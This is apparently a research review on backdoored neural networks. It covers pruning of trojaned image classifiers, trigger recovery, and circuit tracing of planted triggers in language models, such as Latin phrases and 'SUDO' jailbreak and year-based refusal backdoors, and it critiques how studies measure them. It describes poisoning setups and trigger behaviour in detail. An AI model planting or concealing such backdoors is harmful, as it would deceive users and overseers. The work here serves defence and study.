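1. Train the network on the poisoned training set, and save a copy of the weights after the third epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training set).
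2. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values and train again, holding the deleted ones at zero.
4. Go back to step 2.

Each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, so the fraction left after n rounds is 0.8ⁿ. That is about 11% after ten rounds and 0.05% after 34. Sparsity is the fraction deleted, so it is 99.95% after 34 rounds.

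Chen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. They poisoned 1% of the training pictures by adding a square and changing the label to the attacker's target class. The square measured 5 by 5 pixels on the 32-by-32 CIFAR pictures and 64 by 64 pixels on the larger ImageNet pictures. The architectures were ResNet-20s, ResNet-18, VGG-16 and DenseNet-100.

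A backdoored network keeps both its clean accuracy and its backdoor when pruning removes less than 90% of its weights. When more are removed, clean accuracy collapses before the attack success rate does. A ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured trigger kept an attack success rate of 94.49% with 0.05% of its weights, while its clean accuracy fell to 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Chen and colleagues call such a subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket". They locate it without knowing the trigger, using a score based on how much a pruned network's performance changes when they fine-tune it for a few steps. In their first example, which used a grey trigger, this score peaks with more than 99.97% of the weights removed.

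### How many weights are left

Chen and colleagues give percentages, and their published code calls the network ResNet-20. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced this architecture and lists it at 0.27 million parameters. Keeping 0.05% of them leaves about 135 weights, and sparsity above 99.97% leaves fewer than about 80. At 90% sparsity, where the network could still classify ordinary pictures, about 27,000 weights remained. For comparison, the first layer alone has 432 weights, in 16 filters that each have 3 by 3 weights for each of three colours.

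The architecture helps keep the count low. ResNets have shortcuts that add the input of each pair of layers to the pair's output, and in this version the shortcuts contain no weights. If an early layer detects the trigger, the signal can travel along the shortcuts to the end of the network without using another weight. In a network without shortcuts, such as VGG-16, the signal would need at least one surviving weight in every layer.

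The count may also leave out some parameters. ResNet-20 normalises the output of each convolution, normally with an adjustable scale and shift for every channel. With 688 channels, that makes 1,376 parameters. Magnitude pruning usually leaves them in place, and if it did so here, they outnumbered the remaining weights by ten to one.

A bigger difficulty is that Chen and colleagues retrained the remaining weights after every round, so these weights are not a sufficient set of the original network. Each of the 34 retrainings could have moved the trigger's detector onto whatever weights were left. If the 135 weights do respond to the trigger, they show how few weights can learn to do so in this architecture, but the original network may have used many more.

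The choice of survivors still matters. Random pruning didn't produce a subnetwork of this kind, whereas deleting the smallest weights in a single step did, and so did SNIP, another method for scoring weights. The speed of pruning matters too. Removing 10% or 20% per round preserved the trigger, but removing 40% lost it, which Chen and colleagues think was too aggressive. (Anyone who wanted to rebuild the subnetwork would also need to know which 135 of the 270,000 positions survived, and a description length has to include that.)

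### A network that gives the same answer to everything

The pruned ResNet-20s had a clean accuracy of 11.38% and an attack success rate of 94.49%. These scores are close to what a network would get if pruning had destroyed everything useful in it and it assigned every picture to the attacker's target class. Its clean accuracy would be 10%, because the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes, and its attack success rate would be 100%.

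A collapse onto the attacker's class would be unsurprising. A network that can't tell pictures apart makes the fewest training errors by always giving the most common label, and the poisoning makes the attacker's class the most common. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, 5,000 per class. Relabelling 500 pictures from other classes as the attacker's class raises that class to 11% of the training set and leaves each of the others just under 10%.

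The two published figures show that the network doesn't give every picture the same label, but they are compatible with any false-trigger rate from 0% to 98.62%. A clean accuracy of 11.38% means 1,138 correct answers out of 10,000. At most 1,000 of these can come from the attacker's class, so at least 138 pictures from other classes got their own labels. The network therefore gave the attacker's label to at most 98.62% of the unmarked test pictures. It might also have given that label to none of them, with all 1,138 correct answers spread over the other nine classes. In that case, the trigger accounts for the whole attack success rate. If the false-trigger rate is 98.62%, the trigger accounts for none of it, because the network gives the attacker's label slightly more often without the trigger than with it.

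Measuring the false-trigger rate, preferably on pictures from the other nine classes, would settle the question. Chen and colleagues don't report this rate in the paper or its appendix. They also compute the attack success rate over all test pictures, including those already in the attacker's class.

### What the recovered triggers add

Chen and colleagues use the pruned network mainly to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, they search for a small patch that, when pasted onto a set of images, makes the network assign them to that class. The patch consists of a colour pattern and a mask, which sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The mask's size is the sum of these values, so the real 5-by-5 trigger has size 25. A class with an unusually small mask is the suspected target.

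The search can run on images of pure random noise, which spares the defender from having to find clean pictures. To score a recovered patch, Chen and colleagues cut its mask down to the size of the real trigger, paste the patch onto test pictures and count how many get the label. These are the results for the attacker's class on the ResNet-20s with the coloured trigger:

| Network | Mask size (100 noise images) | Attack success rate | Mask size (100 clean pictures) | Attack success rate |
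|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 78.7 | 48.0% | 174.6 | 72.6% |
| Pruned, both behaviours kept | 124.9 | 18.3% | 211.5 | 32.5% |
| Pruned, only the trigger kept | 29.8 | 99.6% | 40.4 | 99.8% |
| Pruned, both behaviours lost | 276.1 | 17.1% | 326.1 | 17.9% |

How strongly the 99.6% suggests that the pruned network still contains the trigger depends on which network Chen and colleagues tested the patch on, and their description of the test doesn't specify this. Their published script for recovering triggers takes a single model file, so they probably tested the patch on the same pruned network they had recovered it from. If so, the 99.6% can't resolve the concern about constant output, because a network that gives every input the attacker's label would score 100% with any patch.

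The mask sizes are more informative. If the pruned network already assigned every clean picture to the attacker's class, the search, which favours small masks, should have shrunk the mask almost to nothing, because no patch would be needed. With 100 clean pictures, the mask ended at 40.4, somewhat larger than the real trigger, so the network probably doesn't assign nearly every picture to that class. It could still assign, say, 60% of clean pictures to it, since the search would then need a patch to convert the other 40%. The search also stops early to save time, so the final mask may be larger than necessary.

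Two of Chen and colleagues' other experiments support the view that the pruned networks really detect a trigger. In one, they ran the search on a pruned network trained only on clean pictures, and the mask sizes for the ten classes ranged from 240 to 476. Extreme pruning alone therefore doesn't produce a network that a small patch can push into one class.

They also tried a trigger that leaves every label correct. They distorted all the training pictures in the attacker's class to make them harder to recognise, and added the trigger to each. This doesn't make any label more common, so nothing would bias a collapsed network toward the attacker's class. Every training picture in that class carried the trigger, so training would also have penalised a network for giving the attacker's label to unmarked pictures. The patch recovered from this pruned network had a mask of only 14.0 and an attack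 success rate of 99.8%. But this result isn't fully reliable either. In ten repetitions with different random seeds, the score meant to locate the right subnetwork missed it three times.

However, a patch can succeed on a network that has lost the trigger. One of the pruned ImageNet classifiers had both low clean accuracy and a low attack success rate for the real trigger. The search still found a patch for the attacker's class that worked on 97.3% of test pictures, and a patch for a different class that worked on 99.6%. This kind of search can exploit any weakness that changes the output, and a badly damaged network may have many that nobody planted. Comparing the real trigger with random patches of the same size on the pruned network would be a better control.

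At least some of these subnetworks probably respond to their triggers, but without a false-trigger rate we can't say that 135 weights are enough to detect a trigger reliably. It is plausible that a trigger needs very little of a network, since Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) showed in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* that a path one channel wide can carry a trigger in a standard image network.

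### Whether triggers outlast ordinary behaviour in later work

Chen and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the features behind a trigger are much more stable under pruning than those behind ordinary classification. Nobody seems to have directly repeated the experiments, but recent work on language models suggests that the conclusion holds for some backdoors but not others.

The closest test is *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), which trained about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. It measured both the attack success rate and the false-trigger rate. The training data paired triggered requests with the same requests without the trigger, answered normally, which teaches the model to make the payload depend on the trigger.

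When Hughes and colleagues pruned such models, the outcome depended on the payload. A backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests faded faster than the model's general ability, the reverse of what Chen and colleagues had found. A backdoor that made the model's answers strongly negative in tone persisted. This may be because the payloads differ in how much of the network they need. Complying with a harmful request requires a competent answer, which depends on much of the model's general ability. A damaged model can still sound negative, and a backdoored image classifier only has to raise the score of one class.

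Hughes and colleagues also encountered the problem with recovered triggers. They tried three gradient-based methods to search for text that sets off the payload, but none found the planted trigger. The searches instead found strings that broke down the model's refusals in general. Another method worked wherever the backdoor itself was effective. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger into prompts, one at a time, and ranked them by how often the payload appeared. This requires the real trigger to be among the candidates, which a defender can't count on, but when the trigger is known, it is a good way to check that a pruned network still responds to that trigger in particular.

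Pruning can create the behaviour one is trying to locate. *Silent Until Sparse* (2025) describes networks that appear clean but respond to a trigger once the user prunes them. Researchers therefore have to run the same test on the unpruned network before treating the surviving weights as part of its circuit.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, avoid the problem of retraining by leaving a backdoored language model's weights unchanged and learning only a mask that keeps or deletes each unit. Whatever the mask keeps was therefore already in the network. In models of about 8 billion weights, they found a backdoor circuit containing 0.42% of the units. Deleting this circuit cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of the model's general performance, so the circuit is a removal set.

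Whether the circuit is also a sufficient set is a separate question, and here constant output becomes a problem again. Yu and colleagues choose the circuit by minimising a loss that includes the terms

β · (error in producing the payload on triggered inputs) − α · (difference from the full network's output on clean inputs)

where α and β are positive constants. The first term rewards the circuit for producing the payload when the trigger is present. The second rewards it for behaving differently from the full network when the trigger is absent. A circuit that produces the payload on every input does well on both, because the full network doesn't produce the payload on clean inputs. The loss therefore can't distinguish a switch from a circuit that is permanently on. That takes the isolated circuit's false-trigger rate, which Yu and colleagues include in their plots.

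## Tracing a trigger through a language model

Activation patching changes a few activations at a time in the whole network, whereas pruning removes parts of the network and tests what is left. Patching can therefore follow a trigger's effect from the layers that detect it to the layers that produce the payload. The most detailed work of this kind uses the Gaperon models and their Latin triggers for French and German. Lasnier and colleagues found that at most ten or so attention heads stand out, most of them late in the 8-billion-weight model. The same five researchers, writing as Kulumba and colleagues, then found many weak heads early in that model and one strong MLP at the end. The two findings are compatible but suggest different sizes for the circuit.

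### Choosing a run to compare with

Patching can only find units whose activations differ between the triggered and untriggered runs, so its results depend heavily on the untriggered input. Lasnier and colleagues used ten fake Latin phrases for each language to average out the quirks of individual phrases.

Kulumba and colleagues first checked which rearrangements of the French trigger still work. The trigger has three words, labeled A, B and C here, which the tokenizer splits into nine tokens.

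| Order of the words | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| A B C (original) | 98.9% |
| A C B | 96.2% |
| C A B | 96.4% |
| B C A | 96.4% |
| B A C | 96.6% |
| C B A | 69.8% |

The untriggered input contained the trigger's nine tokens, shuffled across word boundaries. With this input, the model favoured French on 12% of prompts, against 98% with the real trigger. Using B A C as the untriggered input would have produced the payload in both runs, leaving almost no difference for patching to measure.

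So the model learned a broader trigger than the fixed phrase in its training data. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports a similar result in a small fine-tuned classifier. The intended trigger was a citation of one numbered internet standard, an RFC, but other RFC citations set off the payload 96% of the time, and similar citations of other kinds of document only 17%. It helps to find out which inputs set off a backdoor before measuring its circuit, because the circuit implements the trigger the model learned, which may not be the one the attacker intended.

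For most of their patching, Kulumba and colleagues created the untriggered input by replacing the trigger tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them at the model's input) with random numbers. In six of the ten outputs they inspected, the model then produced junk text such as repeated characters or HTML tags. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, had found that how the input is corrupted can change the result, and recommended replacing tokens with other tokens. Kulumba and colleagues therefore repeated some of their measurements with common English words in place of the trigger.

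The choice between noise and common words changes the scale of the recovery percentage. The French-minus-English score D has a median of about 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with common words. The whole effect is therefore 6.4 points relative to noise and 7.9 relative to common words, so a patch that raises D by one point recovers about 16% of the effect with the noise baseline and 13% with the common-word baseline.

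### Nine tokens into one position

Both studies began by patching the residual stream one layer at a time. Lasnier and colleagues copied it from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one, at each token of the trigger in turn. In the 8-billion-weight model, the signal forms at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers. Across the 1-, 8- and 24-billion-weight models, the range is 7.5% to 25%. In the largest model, the signal forms within the first four to seven layers, so recognising the phrase doesn't seem to take more layers in a deeper network. The exception is the German trigger in the smallest model, whose signal first appears at an earlier token and moves to the last one only around layer 12, well beyond the first 25% of the layers.

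Kulumba and colleagues restored only the last token's position. With noise as the untriggered input, recovery was near zero in the earliest layers and climbed steeply around layers 4 and 5 (of 32, numbered from 0). When they restored all nine positions, recovery was about 100% from layer 0. The information is therefore present from the start, and attention heads in roughly layers 3 to 7 gather it into the last position.

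At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with common words. Kulumba and colleagues explain that the heads in layers 4 to 7 still use the other trigger positions, so noise there corrupts their input. This is probably also why Lasnier and colleagues, who used coherent text as fake triggers, saw the signal form slightly earlier.

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the last position is necessary by replacing the residual stream there, at a single layer of a triggered run, with its untriggered value. This removed about 95% of the effect with common words and over 100% with noise, whichever layer they chose. They conclude that the whole circuit runs through that position.

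Part of this result follows from the architecture. The model computes its next token from the last position, so replacing the final layer's state there must remove the effect, however the circuit works. The result is more informative in the middle layers, because later heads could have read the trigger again from the other eight positions. Localizing the effect to one position doesn't show that the circuit is small, since every layer applies all its weights there and the residual stream at that position holds 4,096 numbers.

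### Late heads that also serve ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues next patched every attention head separately. They averaged each head's output over all triggered inputs and wrote this average into runs with a fake trigger. Averaging keeps what the trigger does consistently and discards what belongs to a particular passage. They scored each head by

Δ = log p(first token of the French continuation, head patched) − log p(same token, nothing patched)

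With natural logarithms, a Δ of 0.69 means that the patch doubled the token's probability.

At most ten attention heads stood out in any of these tests, so Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten in each. In the 8-billion-weight model, ten heads are about 1% of the total, and most of the prominent ones are in the upper third of the network.

They then looked for the heads that carry the output language when there is no trigger. They compared a French passage with its English version, each followed by the same French continuation, and again ranked the heads by Δ. They compared pairs of lists using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share x heads, the index is x / (20 − x).

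The index between a trigger's heads and those of its target language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three models, which means the two lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two random lists of ten from 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average, with an expected index below 0.01. In the 8-billion-weight model, the overlap was five heads for French and six for German. Many of the same heads also carried Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so these heads are not a by-product of the poisoning. The two triggers also share three of their ten heads with each other in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

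Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers take over existing language components instead of forming a separate circuit. The evidence is good for the output end of the circuit but weaker for the rest. Both rankings are based on the probability of a French word, so any head whose output directly favours French will score well in both, regardless of what made the model switch language. An early head that helps recognise the Latin words may have no effect on this score when patched alone.

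The average outputs of the shared heads tend to point in similar directions. For the most strongly overlapping head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its average output after the trigger and after ordinary text in the target language (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where it was 0.13. In the 8-billion-weight model it was 0.37 for French, so even this head does something partly different after the trigger.

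### When ablating the heads changes nothing

If the shared heads are necessary, ablating them should make the target language less likely. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable a text is under the model, and compared the result with ablating the same number of random heads. For German, perplexity rose in all three models, with and without the trigger. For French, it rose noticeably only in the smallest model, with no significant effect in the models with 8 and 24 billion weights.

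They give two explanations, both based on the large amount of French in the training data. The models may default to French, or they may have redundant pathways for French that compensate for the lost heads. The first can't be literally true, because the models continue English text in English when there is no trigger. Redundancy is more plausible, and if it is the cause, this circuit would resemble the duplicated detectors in the four-pixel example, where the trigger still worked after one copy was ablated.

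The measure may also miss an effect. Lasnier and colleagues computed perplexity on a French continuation that they supplied. After its first few words, the model can predict French from the preceding text, even if the trigger no longer works. Measuring the attack success rate on freely generated text would avoid this. Removing the top ten heads has not been shown to disable the French trigger in the two larger models.

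### Many weak early heads and one strong MLP

Kulumba and colleagues patched individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, where the model combines the nine tokens. None of these 128 heads recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%. With the shuffled tokens, all 128 effects were close to zero, so the small contributions depend on the trigger.

Kulumba and colleagues also patched each layer's MLP and each layer's attention as a whole. Patching the last layer's MLP recovered 62% of the effect, and this figure hardly changed when they used common words instead of noise. The attention in layer 17 contributed the next most, at 22%, but its contribution varied widely between prompts. When they set that layer's attention output to zero, the trigger effect did not fall enough to confirm its role.

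These percentages can't be shares of the circuit, because the MLPs in layers 5 to 30 each had a negative effect of 5% to 20%, and those 26 effects total at least 130% in magnitude. Kulumba and colleagues regard the negative effects as an artefact of placing one triggered activation among untriggered ones. They add 62% and 22% to get 84%, and attribute the remaining 16% to scattered contributions and interactions. But the 62% is how much of the effect returns when the last MLP behaves as it did with the trigger, so it includes what the earlier layers contributed.

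Between the early heads and the last MLP, the signal is hard to recognise as French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the residual stream, to distinguish French from English. The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. They classified triggered text as English from about layer 17 to layer 26, although replacing the last position's state in those layers still stopped the trigger from working. The researchers suggest that the signal travels in directions unrelated to the model's ordinary French–English direction. The geometric evidence for this is weak, because the ordinary direction varies from sentence to sentence in those layers. But the mismatch between the probe and patching results does suggest that the trigger doesn't simply activate the normal representation of French early in the network and carry it through the later layers.

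These findings cover only the French trigger. The patching curves for German were too noisy to interpret, which Kulumba and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of German in the training data. Yet *Gaperon* reports that the German trigger worked 98.3% of the time in this model, almost as often as the French one. The model must therefore have a circuit for the German trigger that these tools failed to trace.

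### Why the two studies point to different parts

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Untriggered input | Fake Latin phrase | Mostly noise in place of the trigger |
| Value copied into a head | Average over all triggered inputs | Value from the same prompt's triggered run |
| Measure | Log probability of one French token | Score of French tokens minus English tokens, as a percentage of the full effect |
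| Heads patched one at a time | All layers | Layers 3 to 6 |
| MLPs patched | None | Every layer |

Most of the disagreement comes from the last two rows. Lasnier and colleagues patched only attention heads and whole residual streams, so they could not have identified the last MLP. Kulumba and colleagues could not have identified individual late heads because they patched heads separately only in four early layers.

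The studies mostly agree where they overlap, and neither finds a prominent early head. Copying triggered activations into an untriggered run favours late units. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with a circuit that needs two inputs at once. Restoring one input does nothing while the other is missing, but restoring the unit that combines them brings back the behaviour. A head that has picked up one of the three Latin words is like one of those inputs, while a head in layer 27 comes after the whole phrase has been recognised.

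The two studies' results also overlap at layer 17. Lasnier and colleagues found that head 26 of that layer was among the strongest for both triggers, and Kulumba and colleagues saw their largest attention effect there. The other late heads are harder to match, since no other attention layer came close to 22%. But Δ has no fixed total, so a head can rank in the top ten and still account for only a small share of the effect.

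The estimated size of the trigger depends on how it is measured. The figure of about ten heads includes only the attention heads that, when patched one at a time, most clearly push the model toward the target language. It leaves out the MLPs and probably most of the heads that recognise the phrase. Nobody tested whether these ten heads can produce the switch while the others are ablated, so they may not be sufficient.

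The second study supports a larger circuit, spread over at least four early layers and ending in an MLP with thousands of neurons, but it doesn't give a count. The 20–25% appears to be the sum of ten heads' separate effects. If the early heads have to act together, patching all ten at once could recover far more, and ten could even be nearly enough. Kulumba and colleagues also measured individual heads only with noise, which had almost eliminated recovery at layer 3, so the 3% ceiling may be too low. Patching progressively larger groups of early heads, with ordinary words as the untriggered input, would address both problems.

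### A few directions in the middle

The count is much smaller if we count directions in the residual stream. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to continue the work on the Gaperon models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Antoun and colleagues looked for features active on the trigger's last token but not on translation requests or ordinary text, and then ablated them.

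Their best result for French comes from layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, with a dictionary of 32,768 features. When they replaced the layer's residual stream with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the French trigger still worked on 82% of prompts. Ablating the selected features, at most ten, reduced this to 3%, and most of the output returned to English. The best single feature accounted for 67 of the 79 percentage points of that drop. Adding one feature to untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time. For German, ablation reduced the rate from 92% to zero, but none of the features they tested in this dictionary could induce German by itself. A feature from another autoencoder, trained without triggered text, induced German on 93% of untriggered prompts.

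Features of the attention and MLP outputs in the same layer could perfectly separate triggered text from the controls, but ablating them barely changed the output. In layer 31, features associated with the French trigger were active when the model was about to write French, and ablating them raised the rate of French output from 71% to 77%.

The small count of one to ten directions describes the circuit at only one layer. The circuit also includes the early heads that write those directions and the later layers that turn them into French. The ablation tests used only triggered prompts, so they don't show whether the ablated model could still write French on request. The result also depends on the autoencoders' training data. When Antoun and colleagues trained them on the normal training mixture, without extra triggered examples, ablation at this layer lowered the French rate by at most 38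 points.

### Triggers added by fine-tuning

Before the Gaperon studies, Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, looked for the parts of smaller models that mattered to a trigger. They fine-tuned a toy model (338,000 weights) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million) to switch to toxic output after a trigger. In the toy model, replacing any of the three MLPs with its average output removed the effect completely. The trigger word's embedding had also changed, so that it formed its own cluster inside the network.

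In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, the MLPs in the first few layers mattered most to the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel measured the backdoor's success by the average probability of toxicity that a classifier gave to the output. The backdoor was weak even before ablation, averaging 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Ablating the second and third MLPs together lowered the average with the trigger to 0.12. Replacing them with linear maps that each used only two directions brought it back up to 0.19. Lamparth and Reuel also tried patching in the toy model, but inserting activations from untriggered runs disrupted the model too much to give a clear answer.

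They then froze parts of GPT-2 Medium during the poisoned fine-tuning. Freezing the MLP in layer 22 weakened the backdoor about as much as freezing the one in layer 2, although layers 9 to 24 had played no significant role in the ablations. This suggests that the training process, as well as the trigger, determines which layers hold the circuit.

In later fine-tuned models, the trigger was elsewhere again. Lelle patched groups of weight matrices in the middle and late layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Patching the MLPs' output matrices lowered the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%, while patching one of the attention matrices had no meaningful effect. A different set of matrices in the same MLPs had grown most in the poisoned models, so the size of a weight change is an imperfect guide to its causal role.

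Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, made the circuit easier to count by changing how they trained the backdoor into the model. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, together called an adapter. Each part of the adapter compresses its input to a few dozen numbers, called latents, and expands them again. Their version uses only the most active latents at each token. A tag at the start of the prompt makes the model repeat a sentence expressing hatred, while a different tag leaves its behaviour unchanged.

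They ranked the latents by their contribution to the payload and looked for the shortest list that passed two tests. Ablating the listed latents had to stop the trigger on every test prompt, and keeping only those latents had to preserve it about as well as the whole adapter did. These are the median results for gemma-2-2b, a model with 2 billion weights, over five training runs:

| Layers with an adapter | Latents in total | Circuit in a standard adapter | Circuit in a sparse adapter |
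|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 448 | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| 9 | 4,032 | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| All 26 | 11,648 | 41.2% | 3.4% |

The sparse adapters reduce the circuit by a factor of 4 to 12 with the same trigger and training data. The percentages are a poor guide to absolute size, because in the sparse adapters they fall as the adapter covers more layers, while the circuit grows from about 100 latents to about 300 and then 400. All of these counts cover only what fine-tuning added, because the original network stays intact in both tests.

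Stopping the trigger takes far fewer latents than passing both tests. Masiak and colleagues trained both kinds of adapter for only two models, gemma-2-2b and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In those models, ablating 1.2% to 6.8% of the sparse latents was enough to stop the trigger, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% of the standard ones. In most of the standard adapters, ablating a random set as large as the circuit also stopped the trigger, so a circuit of that size is weak evidence of which latents matter. The second test also omits the false-trigger rate of the kept latents.

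Masiak and colleagues also controlled the training so that the backdoor could form only in certain latents. When they kept a growing number of these and ablated the rest of the adapter, the attack success rate came close to 100% with the first 10 to 30 latents, then fell as they added more, evidently because some of the later latents suppress the payload. The theorem of Hadad and colleagues assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when it gains more units. That assumption fails in these models, so one can't calculate the smallest removal set from the sufficient sets alone.

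## Deleting heads, layers and directions in backdoored language models

Masiak and colleagues looked for the backdoor only in the matrices that fine-tuning added. Searching the whole model is harder because most heads and neurons also have other functions. One approach is to score every unit separately and then delete the highest-scoring ones together.

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, did this for the attention heads of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two chat models with about 7 billion weights and roughly 1,000 heads each. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned, and installed three backdoors:

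- **Fixed refusal.** The phrase "Current year: 2024" at the start of a request makes the model answer with one particular sentence of refusal.
- **Jailbreak.** The word "SUDO" anywhere in a harmful request makes the model comply with it.
- **Wrong label.** Lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a sports article make the model classify it as world news.

### Ranking heads and zeroing the top ones

Yu and colleagues patched heads much as in the Gaperon experiments. They wrote each head's average triggered output at the last token into untriggered runs, one head at a time, and measured how much more probable the payload became:

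score = P(payload, head patched)^(1/n) − P(payload, nothing patched)^(1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens in the payload. Taking the nth root turns the probability of the whole text into an average per token, so payloads don't get tiny scores just for being long. If each token of a ten-token refusal has a probability of 0.5, the whole refusal has a probability of about 0.001, but the root is 0.5.

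They then ran the model on triggered inputs with the outputs of the k highest-scoring heads set to zero. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | Backdoor | No heads zeroed | 4 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 100% | 98.44% | 69.53% |
| Llama-2-7B | Jailbreak | 75.78% | 39.84% | 7.81% | 3.52% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wrong label | 100% | 98.39% | 29.03% | 9.68% |
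| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusal | 100% | 88.28% | 82.42% | 90.62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Jailbreak | 78.91% | 73.44% | 66.80% | 54.30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wrong label | 91.94% | 90.32% | 59.68% | 30.65% |

The ICML 2026 version of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, repeats the abstract's claim that ablating about 3% of the heads is enough to reduce the attack success rate by over 90%. But zeroing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, achieves such a reduction in only two of the six rows of results, the jailbreak and wrong-label backdoors in Llama-2. The fixed-refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5 hardly weakens.

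Part of the problem is that the score measures how much a head can push an untriggered run toward the payload, while deletion tests whether a triggered run needs the head. In Llama-2, one head in layer 30 raised the average probability of the fixed refusal's tokens by about 20 percentage points on its own. Yet after Yu and colleagues zeroed the eight highest-scoring heads, the trigger still worked on 99% of prompts.

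Antoun and colleagues found the same discrepancy with features in layer 31 of the 8-billion-weight Gaperon model. They ranked the features by gradient attribution, which estimates the effect of ablating a feature from how steeply the output changes with it. Three features ranked in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts, but intervening on them did not control the backdoor. As with the late Gaperon heads, a unit can score highly just because it helps produce the payload's words.

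Yu and colleagues didn't report how the models with zeroed heads performed on clean inputs, or the effect of zeroing 32 random heads. Without those controls, one can't tell whether the heads they zeroed were specific to the trigger.

### When the model only rewords its refusal

For the fixed-refusal backdoor, Yu and colleagues counted the trigger as working only if the answer contained the exact sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." In 2026, another researcher trained both models again with this backdoor, repeated the ablations, and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classify each whole answer as good, strange, wrong or refused. The researcher labelled 280 of the answers by hand and estimated Gemini's accuracy at about 95%.

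With the original test, the results for Llama-2 were close to the published ones. Zeroing 32 heads reduced the attack success rate to 65% on new prompts, so the ablation appeared to work about a third of the time. But counting every refusal as a successful attack raised the rate to about 99%, which means the ablation worked on only about 1% of prompts. In 58 of 256 answers, the model had merely switched to some variation of "We are sorry", and most of the ablation's other apparent successes were refusals too.

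In Qwen2.5, zeroing heads restored some good answers to triggered requests but also produced more wrong ones. The exact-sentence rates were less stable. Between 16 and 32 zeroed heads, the rate rose from 82% to 91% in the original experiment but fell from 94% to 81% in the repeat. The rise is weak evidence that some of the later heads suppress the payload, because the pattern reversed when the model was retrained.

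The repeat also included the missing test on clean inputs. As more heads were zeroed, both models gave worse answers to ordinary requests and began to refuse harmless requests that didn't contain the trigger. Qwen2.5's ordinary answers got worse once two heads were zeroed, but its trigger weakened only once four were. Zeroing the heads therefore raised the false-trigger rate before it lowered the attack success rate. These heads may also contribute to ordinary behaviour, like the Gaperon heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified, or zeroing them may just disrupt the model.

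Whether a set of heads counts as a removal set depends on how the test decides that the trigger has stopped working. The 32 heads in Llama-2 looked like a partial removal set for the fixed refusal because the test matched only one wording of the payload. The tests for the other two backdoors have different weaknesses. In the wrong-label test, a damaged model that labels a sports article "Business" counts as cured. The jailbreak test checks for a list of refusal phrases and counts any answer without them as a successful attack, so nonsense counts as a working trigger and a model that refuses everything counts as cured. The low rates for Llama-2 in the table, 9.68% for the wrong label and 3.52% for the jailbreak, may well be real, but confirming them would require the clean accuracy for the first and the refusal rate on harmless requests for the second.

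The share of refusals is a better measure of whether this trigger still works than the share of bad answers, because a model that no longer refuses but gets its facts wrong has lost the payload and some of its ability. The share of good answers shows whether clean behaviour has survived.

### Subtracting one direction instead of 32 heads

Yu and colleagues also summed the average triggered outputs of the same 32 heads into a single vector and subtracted it from the residual stream at the last token of one layer. At the best layer, this reduced the fixed refusal's attack success rate from 100% to 4.69% in Llama-2 and to 25% in Qwen2.5. Vectors made from 32 random heads left it at about 90% and 93%, respectively. Adding the vector to untriggered inputs produced the refusal 66% of the time in Llama-2 and 48% in Qwen2.5.

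So one direction seems to control the trigger much better than the 32 heads it came from. Subtracting the vector is better understood as a push away from the payload, strong enough to outweigh the contributions of other units. It doesn't undo what the 32 heads did, because the vector includes the outputs of heads from many layers, some of which have not yet run when the vector is subtracted. The vector also contains each head's whole average output on triggered inputs, including whatever the head would have produced without the trigger.

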